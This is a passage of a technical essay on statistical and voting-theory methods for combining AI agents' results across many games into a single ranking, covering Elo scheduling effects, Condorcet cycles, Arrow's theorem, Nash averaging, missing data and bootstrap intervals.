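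When a single strength per agent doesn't fit all the games, the ratings also depend on which matches the scheduler chose. Suppose X and Y are equally good in both chess and bargaining, while Z is weaker. X scores 99% against Z in chess and 55% in bargaining, and Y and Z don't meet. If X plays 40 matches against each opponent in each game, its average score against Z is 77%, a rating lead of 210 points. But a scheduler would stop the chess matches against Z after about two, because the result is obvious. Z then accounts for only two of X's 42 chess matches but still half of its 80 bargaining matches. If both games have equal total weight, X's average score against Z falls to 59% and its lead to 62 points, even though no agent has played any better or worse.

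Plomecka and colleagues found this effect in their own system. They removed each model in turn and simulated its return, drawing match results from the ratings for the individual games. The top three models returned with ratings 61 to 71 points below their published ones, while GPT-5.6 Luna's was 22 points higher. Luck explained at most 2.5 points. The shifts came from the schedule. When two models were at least 400 points apart, the simulated scheduler usually stopped after two matches, whereas the live one had played seven on average. With fewer lopsided matches, all ratings moved towards the middle. The shifts for the top three models were several times the width of the published intervals, which is about 14 points.

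New entrants can also change the gap between two old models. Between the two editions, Sol lost 21.5 points and Opus 5 gained 1.2, although neither model nor its software had changed. Most of their new matches were against newcomers or against old models with new software. The November edition also drops Opus 5's Word Association matches, which may explain some of the difference. The leaderboard holds the average rating of 15 unchanged models constant to keep its numbers comparable, but the individual ratings of those models can still change.

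Despite these problems, six other ways of combining the same results put the models in broadly similar orders. The rating is a reasonable summary of who tends to win in this mix of games and opponents, but it predicts individual matches poorly, and ratings from the game being played are much better for that. One could also rescale the ratings from each game and average them, which doesn't assume that a model is equally strong in every game. But somebody would have to choose the scale for each game, as with any other score normalisation.

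### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Even in a single game, a model that gives each agent one strength score can predict results wrongly. If A scores above B and B above C, the model must predict that A will usually beat C. But actual results can form a cycle. A cautious poker player may beat a reckless one, who beats a third player, who beats the cautious one.

Suppose each of the three agents in such a circle wins nine of its ten matches against the next. Each then has ten points from 20 matches, so the fit rates them equally and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every match, when the true chance is 90% or 10%. More matches would only make the equal ratings more precise.

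An uneven schedule makes the result worse. If A and B play 100 matches instead of ten, and A still wins 90% of them, the best fit puts A 289 points above B and 144 above C. It predicts that A beats C in 70% of their matches, but C wins 90% of them. A leads the table only because the organisers scheduled more matches against B, which A usually beats.

A milder version is harder to notice. Suppose A beats B 8–4 and B beats C 8–4, but A and C split their 12 matches. The best-fitting ratings are 39, 0 and −39. They predict that A wins 56% of its matches against B and 61% against C, and that B wins 56% against C. The actual shares were 67%, 50% and 67%. The order looks sensible, and you can see the poor fit only by comparing predicted and actual results for each pair. This comparison needs many matches. In Dark Hex, Opus 5 and Sol have nearly equal ratings, yet Opus 5 won 25 of their 40 matches.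 Equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided about 15% of the time, so this result doesn't show that Opus 5 has a special advantage against Sol.

Combining the results of several games can also produce circles, even if no single game contains one. Organisers should therefore publish the full table of pairwise results alongside the ratings.

### Opponents that stay the same

Game Arena's ratings depend on which models are in the pool, because the models play one another. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests language models against fixed programs from Botzone, an online platform with more than 200,000 game-playing bots. Its eight games range from tic-tac-toe and chess to poker and mahjong.

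Each game has a ladder of opponents. Level 0 plays random legal moves, and each higher level typically beats the one below it in 70% to 90% of matches. Where enough bots exist, a level contains up to four, built in different ways, so that a model can't advance by exploiting one bot's habits. A model starts at the bottom and moves up as long as it wins at least half of its matches. At the level where it stops, Li and colleagues double its win rate and call the result its progress. A model that wins 34% of its matches against level 1 has a rating of level 1 and 68% progress.

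Like a fixed panel of reference agents, the ladder keeps ratings comparable from year to year. It also needs fewer pairings than a full tournament when the pool is growing. In a full tournament, each new model has to play every existing one, so the total number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models, while with a fixed ladder it grows in proportion to the number of models.

Li and colleagues tested eight models that are now old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best overall. In Reversi it reached level 4 with 75% progress, while GPT-5.2 stopped at level 1 with 73%. (These percentages must be progress, although the published table labels them win rates, because a win rate of 75% would have taken the model to the next level.) When four of the models played each other in a small Reversi tournament, Gemini 3 Pro Preview won 11 of its 12 matches and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second, as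 expected from their levels.

How well the ladder works depends on the bots. In chess, the steps between levels were too big, so four of the five large models stopped at level 1 with no progress. The ladder couldn't separate these four, though direct matches might have. In poker, Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat the strongest available bots, so its true level is unknown.

The steps between levels are also uneven. A 70% win rate against the level below corresponds to 147 Elo points and a 90% win rate to 382, so one step can be more than twice as large as another in the same game. A finer measure would be to give each bot a fixed Elo rating, then find the rating at which the new model's expected score against the bots equals its actual score.

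Li and colleagues also exclude draws from the win rate, except in tic-tac-toe. A model with one win, no losses and 31 draws would have a win rate of 100%, the same as a model that won all 32 matches. If draws counted as half wins, the first model's win rate would be 52%.

Finally, the ladder doesn't solve how to combine games. Li and colleagues warn that levels are comparable only within a game, because each game has its own set of bots. Even the same kind of opponent can vary greatly in strength between games. In DECE, a standard search program scored 83% against language models in Brass and 0% in Wingspan. Averaging a model's levels over eight games would therefore repeat the original mistake of adding scores in different units. The levels do give each game a stable score that doesn't depend on other models, and those scores can then be ranked or rescaled.

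## Treating games as voters

Voting theory has long studied how to combine many people's rankings into one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applies it to AI agents under the name Voting-as-Evaluation. Each game is a voter, each agent is a candidate, and the order of the agents within a game is that game's ballot. The games' scores don't have to share units, because a ballot records only the order, and designers can give an important game extra votes. Average rank gives the same order as the Borda count, one of many voting rules.

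### Majorities can run in a circle

The most obvious alternative is to compare the agents two at a time and let the majority of games decide. An agent that wins more games than it loses against every rival is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied such votes in 1785. Sometimes there isn't one, as three of the games in *Orak* show:

| Game | First | Second | Third |
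| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pokémon Red | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-pro | o3-mini |
| Super Mario | Gemini-2.5-pro | o3-mini | GPT-5 |
| 2048 | o3-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-pro |

GPT-5 beats Gemini-2.5-pro in two of the three games, Gemini-2.5-pro beats o3-mini in two, and o3-mini beats GPT-5 in two. Whichever model is ranked first, another model beats it in two of the three games. If all orders are equally likely, three agents and three games produce such a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%. With more agents, it becomes more likely that no agent beats each of the others in most games.

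### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem isn't peculiar to majorities. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for benchmarks. With at least three agents and three games, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning for a benchmark | A rule that breaks only this one |
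| --- | --- | --- |
| Universality | The rule gives a full ranking, without circles, whatever the results of the games | Pairwise majority |
| Unanimity | If A beats B in every game, A ranks above B | Listing the agents alphabetically |
| Independence | The order of A and B depends only on how each game orders those two | Average rank |
| No dictator | No single game always decides the order | Ranking by chess alone |

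The proof is short for rules that treat all games alike and all agents alike. If A beats B in two of three games without ties, independence means that their ranking can depend only on that two-to-one result, and the rule must treat every other two-to-one result the same way. Ranking the winner of two games higher produces a circle in the table above, and ranking the loser higher produces the same circle in reverse.

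The remaining possibility is to rank A and B level. Suppose the three games give the orders ABC, ACB and BAC. A beats B in two games and B beats C in two, so A is level with B and B is level with C, which makes A level with C. But A beats C in all three games, so unanimity requires A to rank above C. Arrow's full theorem shows that giving up equal treatment doesn't help either, because the only rules left let one game determine the order.

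Average rank violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding a new agent can reverse the order of two existing ones. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a mean of scores rescaled against fixed references, because that mean uses the margins between agents as well as their order. It satisfies independence, but the resulting ranking depends on which references are chosen.

### Four rules on one table

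We can compare the main rules by adding two more *Orak* games to the three above. The three models rank in the same order on Stardew Valley as on Pokémon Red, and in the same order on Street Fighter III as on 2048. Over the five games, GPT-5 beats Gemini-2.5-pro 4–1, Gemini-2.5-pro beats o3-mini 3–2, and o3-mini beats GPT-5 3–2.

| Rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Borda | GPT-5 has 6 points, o3-mini 5 and Gemini-2.5-pro 4 |
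| Copeland | All three are level |
| Kemeny | A tie between two rankings, one led by GPT-5 and one by o3-mini |
| Maximal lottery | o3-mini gets 60%, GPT-5 20% and Gemini-2.5-pro 20% |

Copeland's rule counts how many rivals an agent beats in a majority of games. Here each model beats one rival and loses to one. The rule treats a 3–2 win and a 5–0 win the same, so it discards even more information than average rank does. With an even number of games, two agents can also tie. Equally good agents do so with probability 37.5% over four games and about 25% over ten.

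Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, summed over all games. The ranking GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-pro, o3-mini has six: one game disagrees with placing GPT-5 above Gemini-2.5-pro, two with placing Gemini-2.5-pro above o3-mini, and three with placing GPT-5 above o3-mini. The ranking o3-mini, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-pro also has six, so the two tie. Borda's order has seven. Such ties are a risk with few games, because the majorities are small whole numbers and often equal.

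A maximal lottery comes from a game in which two players each secretly pick an agent. If one player picks GPT-5 and the other Gemini-2.5-pro, the first player earns three points, because GPT-5 won three more games than it lost against Gemini-2.5-pro. The lottery is the mix of picks that no opposing pick can beat on average. Against the mix in the table, picking GPT-5 earns 3 points 20% of the time and loses 1 point 60% of the time, for an average of zero. The other two picks also average zero.

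The percentages don't measure quality. o3-mini gets a large share because only it beats GPT-5, which would otherwise benefit from its 4–1 record against Gemini-2.5-pro. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the agents that have a share in the lottery, rerun it on the rest, and repeat.

They also list what the rules guarantee:

| Rule | Puts a Condorcet winner first | Unaffected by copies of an agent | Keeps a winner that two groups of games agree on | Work for $k$ agents |
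| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borda | No | No | Yes | Add up $k$ totals |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No | Compare $k(k-1)/2$ pairs |
| Kemeny | Yes | No | No | Up to $k!$ rankings |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Solve a linear program |

The fourth column shows whether an agent that wins on the board games and also on the video games must win on the two sets combined. No rule that names a winner without using chance can guarantee this and also always choose the Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries do both by assigning probabilities to the agents.

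Computing time is rarely an obstacle for a small benchmark. Fifteen agents have about 1.3 trillion possible rankings, but a program can find Kemeny's ranking by working through the 32,768 subsets of the agents. The number of games hardly affects the running time, since all four rules need only the pairwise results.

When there is a Condorcet winner, Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries all put it first. In the full *Orak* table, the Condorcet winner is GPT-5. It beats Gemini-2.5-pro and GPT-4o by seven games to five, o3-mini by six to five with one tie, and the other 11 models by wider margins. With midranks, however, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-pro have the same average rank. Similarly, o3-mini beats GPT-4o by seven games to five but has a worse average rank.

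This doesn't settle which model is better. If Park and colleagues had left out Darkest Dungeon and Slay the Spire, o3-mini would have beaten GPT-5 by five games to four, and the circle would have returned. Majority rules protect the order of two agents from changes in the pool of agents, but they are as sensitive to the choice of games as average rank is.

### Evidence from Atari and Diplomacy

With many games and a clear leader, voting rules tend to agree. Lanctot and colleagues applied nine of them to published scores of eight learning programs on 54 Atari games. The programs finished in a different order in every game, yet all nine rules put Rainbow first. Only A3C changed places relative to the others. It came fourth under Kemeny's rule, fifth under Borda and Copeland, and second under plurality, which counts only first places. A3C learns by a different method from the other seven, and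 its results were more uneven, though they included many first places.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested how well the rules predict new results, using 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. They ranked the players on most of the games and counted the pairs of players that this ranking put in the wrong order in the rest. Copeland's rule made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo, while Borda made significantly more than Elo. This result may not apply to a complete score table, because there were 52,958 players and each ballot ranked only a tiny share of them.

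Incomplete ballots like these are the motivation for Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*. Their method approximates Kemeny's ranking by giving each agent $a$ a rating $\theta_a$ and minimising

$$\sum_{j}\ \sum_{a \text{ beats } b \text{ in } j}\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_a-\theta_b)/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the terms change. A result that clearly agrees with the ratings adds almost nothing to the sum, and one that clearly disagrees adds almost 1, so the sum is close to the number of disagreements. The sum changes smoothly with the ratings, so a computer can improve them in small steps without searching through whole rankings. A Bradley–Terry fit also works with missing results, but its penalty for an upset keeps growing with the gap in ratings.

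That difference can change which agent ranks first. In an example with five events, agent A beats B by four events to one, but C beats both A and B by three to two, which makes C the Condorcet winner. Elo still gives A and C the same rating because both have six wins and four losses. Minimizing the new loss always puts a Condorcet winner first.

On 865 sets of real rankings, the method disagreed with the optimal ranking on between 0% and 4.3% of pairs on average. In simulated tournaments, it came closest to the true ranking when at least 59% of the data were missing. On the Diplomacy games, it predicted held-out results better than Elo and the earlier voting rules did.

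*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, is less conclusive. Each method receives one pair of scores at a time and updates its ranking. On simulated data from 57 Atari games, the soft Condorcet method had an average error of 0.019 in finding and ordering the top three agents, compared with 0.033 for Elo and 0.24 for averaging rescaled scores. But the true ranking of the Atari agents is unknown, so the paper used Kemeny's ranking in its place. This gave soft Condorcet an advantage, because it approximates Kemeny's ranking.

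In artificial data with a known true ranking, all scores were on one scale. When the tasks largely agreed, plain averaging had the lowest error, at 0.003, compared with 0.009 for Elo and 0.012 for the soft Condorcet method. When the tasks disagreed more, the best method concentrated on a small set of tasks, chosen to represent every sizeable group of tasks with similar rankings. This is a sensible way to reduce a large collection of tasks, but it is less useful with only five games.

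### Nash averaging

Some voting rules are immune to copies of an agent, but a copied game still counts as another voter with the same ballot. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method meant to ignore both kinds of copy. It uses an imagined contest between two players. One picks an agent and wants a high score, and the other picks a task and wants a low one. Each may pick at random, using any mix of probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. An agent's rating, called its Nash average, is its expected score when tasks are drawn from the second player's equilibrium mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the picks most evenly.

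Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which adding a near-copy of one task reverses the ranking by plain average. The last column below gives the Nash averages, which are the same with and without the near-copy.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Mean of three | Mean of four | Nash average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 85.06 |
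| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.00 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

In equilibrium, the task-picker chooses task 1 about 70% of the time and task 3 about 30%. The agent-picker chooses A 61% of the time and C 39%. The task-picker doesn't choose the near-copy because task 3 already gives this mix of agents a slightly lower score. If the copy were exact, the two versions would share the 30% and every rating would stay the same. Copying an agent also leaves the ratings unchanged, for the same reason. The designer can therefore include every available task without checking for duplicates.

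The example also shows the main drawback of Nash averaging, which gives Task 2 no weight although it separates the agents well. In a 2023 study, Lanctot and colleagues found that on the Atari data with eight programs, Nash averaging used only four of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie for first place. When they added a human and a random player, the method again used four games, but only one of them was the same. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, it used two tasks and put most of the weight on the one task in which GPT-4 wasn't first. GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo.

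The same happens in *Orak*. Nash averaging needs comparable scores, so Balduzzi and colleagues first rescale each task's scores from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. The task-picker then puts 51% of the weight on 2048, 30% on Pokémon Red, 17% on StarCraft II, 3% on Baba Is You and none on the other eight games. Gemini-2.5-pro, GPT-5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 tie for first with 0.57, and GPT-4o falls to 0.42. Half the weight is on 2048, which GPT-4o, Claude-3.7 and Gemini-2.5-pro play about as well as a random agent.

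Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash "a harsh master" and acknowledge that a designer may have good reason to disagree with its weights. On their Atari data, with 20 agents, a human tied with the best programs. They took this as a sign that the Atari collection contains too many games that suit programs. That may be true, but a method that picks out the tasks on which the leading agents do worst would tend to give this result anyway. In a benchmark of five games, the designer can spot a duplicate by inspection, so I see little reason to accept these weights to protect against copies.

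Nash averaging handles only two players with opposite interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players with any interests. Its motivating case is Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to a prompt. Anybody can submit many similar prompts that suit one model, and a rating based on average results will reward that model. Marris and colleagues treat the comparison as a game in which two players each pick a model and a third picks a prompt. Their method finds the equilibrium in which players would lose as much as possible by switching to any other choice, and rates each choice by how little a player would lose by switching to it. They prove that adding copies of a choice doesn't change the ratings, but they don't measure whether the ratings are more accurate, and argue that there is no general standard for judging ratings.

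*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate maximal lottery for each context, such as a prompt, a task or a group of users, instead of a single overall winner. It uses data in which people have compared only some of the agents. For games, this would mean one set of winners for chess and another for bargaining. That helps someone choosing an agent for a known purpose, but it doesn't determine which agent is best overall.

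### When majorities don't run in circles

Arrow's universality condition requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, but real rankings seldom vary that much. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns in rankings that prevent majority preferences from forming a circle. Under each pattern, pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's other conditions, though the first two patterns also require an odd number of voters.

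- Rankings are single-peaked if one can line up the agents so that each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes agents less the further they are from it in either direction. Voters who care about speed might prefer the small models at one end, and those who care about accuracy the larger ones.
- Rankings are group-separable if every set of agents splits into two groups such that each voter puts one whole group above the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better.
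- Rankings are distance-restricted if no two voters disagree on more than one pair of agents.

Gordienko and colleagues tested the patterns on language models' MMLU results. The voters were metrics within one subject, such as accuracy, speed and output length. At least one pattern held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. Majority voting produced a ranking without cycles in 93.7% of the individual cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

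The figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, 80.8% of cases had no circles. Some circles involved well-known models, including one in formal logic where majorities put GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Chess, poker and a farming game probably have less in common than several measures of accuracy do, so the patterns are likely to hold less often in a game benchmark.

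With three agents, single-peakedness requires that at least one of them never comes last. GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-pro and o3-mini fail this test in *Orak*, since each is last of the three in some game. But such patterns are sufficient, not necessary, for a consistent majority order, and the majorities among these three do form one over all 12 games.

If the patterns fail, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the majorities directly. If these contain a circle, designers can look for an agent that beats all the others. If there isn't one, they can report the smallest group whose members all beat every agent outside it. In the ten-game version of *Orak*, that group is GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-pro and o3-mini. Reporting all three describes those results more accurately than naming a single winner.

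### Diverse games and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt found that benchmarks with more varied tasks have less stable rankings. They measure diversity as

$$D = 1-\frac{12\sum_{i}(S_i-\bar S)^2}{N^2(k^3-k)},$$

where $S_i$ is the sum of agent $i$'s ranks over the $N$ tasks and $\bar S$ is the average of these sums. Diversity is 0 if all the tasks rank the agents identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random.

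They measure sensitivity by searching for the irrelevant changes that most disturb the overall ranking. In benchmarks that use win rates, they rank the top fifth of the models and then add weaker ones. In benchmarks that average scores, they mix random labels into some tasks, which shrinks the gaps between models in those tasks without reordering them. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and 11 that use rankings, the more diverse benchmarks tended to be more sensitive. None achieved a better trade-off between diversity and sensitivity than a straight line between two extremes: one task repeated many times and a set of random rankings.

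The search looks for the worst case, so it doesn't show how often such changes would happen by accident. Stability also isn't worth having for its own sake, because the most stable benchmark is a single task. But the trade-off between diversity and stability helps explain why the top of a ranking is so fragile. The formula uses the same sum as the Friedman test, so diversity can be calculated from the earlier statistics. It is 0.36 for all 15 models in *Orak* and 0.90 for the six strongest. Large models beat small ones across the games, but the order of the strongest models varies almost at random from one game to the next.

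### Training on the test games

One finding favours rank-based rules. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (May 2026), a developer would have to train a typical model on 22 of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test suite, to bring it to the top by mean win rate. The figure is only 13 under the arithmetic mean, and 12 under the median and pairwise majority.

The calculation holds the rivals fixed and also makes some assumptions that favor the developer. It assumes that training on a task gives the model a perfect score there without making it worse at other tasks, and that every task takes the same effort to train on. In practice, a perfect score is unlikely, and training on leaked test data can make a model worse at other tasks.

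The gap between 22 and 13 arises because the leader of a large benchmark is near the top in almost every task, while its scores are well short of perfect. If the leader averages $L$ and the developer's model $t$, on a scale where a trained task counts as 1, the share of tasks to train on is roughly

$$\frac{L-t}{1-t}.$$

If the leader's mean win rate is 0.95 and the model's is 0.5, the model needs perfect scores in 90% of the tasks, or 22 of 24, to catch up. If they are ranked by mean score instead, with means of 0.74 and 0.45, it needs them in 53%, or 13 tasks. Fewer tasks are enough because a perfect score is 0.26 above the leader's mean score, while a win rate of 1 is only 0.05 above the leader's mean win rate.

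A "typical" model here ranks in the middle of the table, and few developers would try to get such a model to first place. Only about 1% of the models could come first under the arithmetic mean by training on five tasks or fewer, and about 0.5% could under mean win rate. Models already close to the top need to train on only a few tasks to come first under either rule.

A benchmark with few games can look quite different. In *Orak*, the leaders have a mean win rate of only 81.8%, so each trained game also brings a larger surplus in win rate. Here is how many of the 12 games a developer would have to train on if training gave a score of 100:

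| Model | By average rank | By mean score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude-3.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B (the middle model) | 7 | 5 |

Average rank is harder than mean score to rig in favor of the middle model or Claude-3.7, but easier to rig in favor of o3-mini. Fixing o3-mini's failure in Pokémon Red would move it from tied for last to first in that game, which would be enough to give it the best average rank. By mean score, it would still be behind Gemini-2.5-pro.

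If the shares from BIG-Bench Hard applied to a suite of five games, a developer would have to train on all five to manipulate the ranking under mean win rate, and on three under the arithmetic mean. A developer willing to train on three games could probably train on five. The calculation also assumes that training on one game doesn't improve play in another, but it may if the games are similar. For a suite this small, keeping some games or levels secret should protect the ranking better than any voting rule.

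## Checking whether a cross-game ranking holds up

Researchers can test a ranking with data they already have, whichever rule produced it. They should start with any missing scores in the table, because every later check depends on how they fill those gaps.

### When some results are missing

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) says that missing results for whole tasks are increasingly common, partly because large models are expensive to run. In Game Arena, 11 of the 39 models have no poker results and two have no Word Association results.

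When some agents haven't played every game, researchers usually average each agent's ranks over the games it played, rank it last in the games it missed, compare agents only on the games they all played, or fit a model such as Bradley–Terry to the available results.

*Orak* shows how much the choice matters. In Pokémon Red, o3-mini scored zero and shared last place with seven other models. Suppose Park and colleagues had never run o3-mini on that game. Here are the resulting average ranks, with the leader in bold.

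| Treatment | o3-mini | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gap (actual result) | 4.04 | **3.54** | **3.54** | 3.75 |
| Average over games played | **3.36** | 3.54 | 3.54 | 3.75 |
| Last place for the missing game | 4.33 | **3.54** | **3.54** | 3.75 |
| Only games that all models played | **3.36** | 3.68 | 3.77 | 3.64 |

If o3-mini had skipped its worst game, it would have moved from fourth place to first. Comparing models only on the games they all played doesn't help, because that drops the same bad result. A Bradley–Terry fit would also put o3-mini first, because it assumes that a model is about as strong in the game it skipped as in the others. Of these methods, only scoring the skipped game as a last-place finish keeps o3-mini behind the leaders.

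Ranking an agent last in a game where it has no result is unfair if the result is missing for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, putting Gemini 4 Carbon last in Game Arena's poker would punish it for coming out after the poker data ended. Last place is reasonable if the agent crashed, ran out of time or withdrew. If the organisers hadn't scheduled it yet, it is better to compare agents only on the games they have all played, or to fit a model to the available results.

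When nobody knows why a result is missing, one can calculate the ranking for the best and worst possible results. If o3-mini had come first in Pokémon Red, it would lead the overall ranking with an average rank of 3.17. If it had come last, it would be fourth overall. Readers who see both results can tell that o3-mini's place depends on the missing game.

Averaging ranks over the games played is also misleading when the games have different numbers of entrants. Coming 20th among the 28 models in Game Arena's poker means beating 30% of rivals, while coming 20th among 39 in chess means beating half. Averaging the share of rivals beaten instead of the rank fixes this.

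Restricting the comparison to common games also changes what the ranking measures. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined a collection of web tasks in which one of four agents, Llama 3.3, had no runs on the visual tasks. Comparing the agents on the other three task groups, weighted equally, lowered every agent's score, by up to 5.1 points, but left their order unchanged. The result compares the four agents fairly on non-visual tasks but does not show which is best at visual ones.

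Game Arena fits a statistical model to its incomplete results. Plomecka and colleagues refit it using only the 26 AI models with no missing results, and five of the 325 pairs switched order.

### Resampling runs and resampling games

The next check is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new data sets at random from the existing one. To resample runs, the evaluator draws from each agent's runs in each game, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then recalculates the scores, ranks and average ranks, and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of an agent's average ranks form its interval.

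Resampling games means drawing $N$ columns of the score table with replacement and averaging each agent's ranks over those columns, so a game drawn twice counts twice.

Resampling runs estimates how much the ranking would change if the agents played the same games again, while resampling games estimates how much it would change with a different sample of games from the same source. Intervals from resampling games are usually wider, and they already include the random variation between runs because that variation affects every game's score.

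Most published intervals for game benchmarks reflect only the variation between runs. The intervals for Game Arena and DECE, for example, come from resampling matches while keeping all ten games in every sample. This is partly for convenience, since a leaderboard may have 147,015 matches but only ten games. The resulting intervals are correct for those ten games, but readers who take them as margins of error for general ability will be far too confident.

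Resampling of runs also has to account for which results are independent. Plomecka and colleagues tried five ways of grouping the matches. The average interval is 12.7 rating points wide if every team match counts as four separate records, 13.8 if each match counts once, and 14.6 with the grouping that gives the widest intervals.

With very few runs, the bootstrap can miss the noise altogether. GPT-5 cleared the level in all three of its Baba Is You runs, so every resample gives it a score of 100. But a model with a 70% chance of clearing the level on each run would also clear it three times in a row about a third of the time.

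### Why five games are too few to resample

This table shows how far GPT-5 ranks ahead of Gemini-2.5-pro in each of the five *Orak* games used earlier to compare means and medians. The ranks are among all 15 models.

| Ace Attorney | Her Story | Stardew Valley | StarCraft II | Baba Is You |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 place ahead | 1 ahead | 3 ahead | 5 behind | 1.5 ahead |

On average, GPT-5 is ahead by 0.3 places. If we bootstrap the five games, GPT-5 leads in 62% of the resamples, Gemini-2.5-pro leads in 34%, and they tie in the rest. These percentages are a poor measure of confidence in the ranking because they mostly reflect how often StarCraft II is drawn. GPT-5 leads in every resample that leaves it out (about a third of them), and Gemini-2.5-pro leads in every resample that includes it at least twice (about a quarter). The bootstrap also can't show how a sixth game would turn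 out, because it assumes that any new game would resemble one of these five.

The intervals are also too short. Resampling five games underestimates the true spread by about 11%, based on the average variance, and the method also does not account for how imprecisely five games determine the spread. Even if an agent's advantage follows a bell curve across games, an interval labelled 95% will contain the true average only about 85% of the time.

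Resampling the games fails completely as a check when one agent wins all five, because that agent then leads in 100% of the resamples. But if two agents were equally good, one of them would still win all five games in one case out of 16.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, give a method with a guarantee for small samples. It predicts an agent's rank in a new task drawn from the same source. The idea is that if the new task is no different in kind from the $N$ old ones, the agent's rank there is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list of its old ranks. The chance that it falls outside their whole range is then at most

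$$\frac{2}{N+1}.$$

With five games this is one in three, so the best possible guarantee is 67%. A 95% guarantee requires 39 games. Neuhof and Benjamini then subtract an allowance for noise in the old ranks. In their examples, with 51 and 57 tasks, they accept a guarantee of 45% to get intervals narrow enough to be useful.

If we ignore the noise in the ranks, the range of an agent's ranks across *Orak*'s 12 games has at least about an 85% chance of including its rank in a thirteenth game. That range is first to eighth for GPT-5 and first to a tie for 13th for Gemini-2.5-pro. The guarantee holds only if the games were drawn at random from some larger collection, but Park and colleagues picked popular games from six genres, and no resampling method can correct for that.

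### Close agents make the bootstrap overconfident

Even with plenty of data, resampling can make a small lead look more reliable than it is. Suppose A and B are equally good, but luck has put A ahead by one standard error. Bootstrap resamples are centered on this lead, so A comes out ahead in 84% of them, although it would lead in only half of all fresh samples.

In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, bootstrap intervals for ranks contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but 66% when some were. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against using bootstrap intervals for ranks because institutions such as hospitals or schools tend to differ little.

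One remedy is to draw fewer items in each resample than the data contain. If each resample has a quarter as many tasks, the noise doubles and A leads in only 69% of the resamples. In a ranking of schools, *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) found that drawing fewer items made the intervals 58% longer on average. The widest interval covered 81% of the possible ranks.

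Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, apply this remedy to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They draw 268 tasks at a time and rank all 173 entries on each draw. The two entries that shared first place, with 79.2%, came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%.

The same calculation shows that the leaders' score is probably too high, because whoever comes first has usually been lucky as well as good. Xu and colleagues estimate that this effect, known as the winner's curse, added 0.9 points here. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

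With five games, their formula would draw four at a time, which hardly changes anything. Neuhof and Benjamini instead test each pair of agents and count the significant differences. If $b$ rivals are significantly better than an agent and $c$ are significantly worse, its place among $k$ agents lies between $b+1$ and $k-c$. The same counting works with tests on average ranks. In *Orak*, no model is significantly better than GPT-5 and six are significantly worse, so its place is between first and ninth.

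### Leaving out one game at a time

Removing each game in turn is easier to explain than the bootstrap, and it shows which games the result depends on. In *Orak*, any of four models can come first, depending on which game is removed.

Game Arena's ranking is much steadier. When each of its ten games is removed in turn, Kendall's tau between the reduced ranking and the full one ranges from 0.930 to 0.973, which means that between 10 and 26 of the 741 pairs of models change order. The same four models hold the top four places every time.

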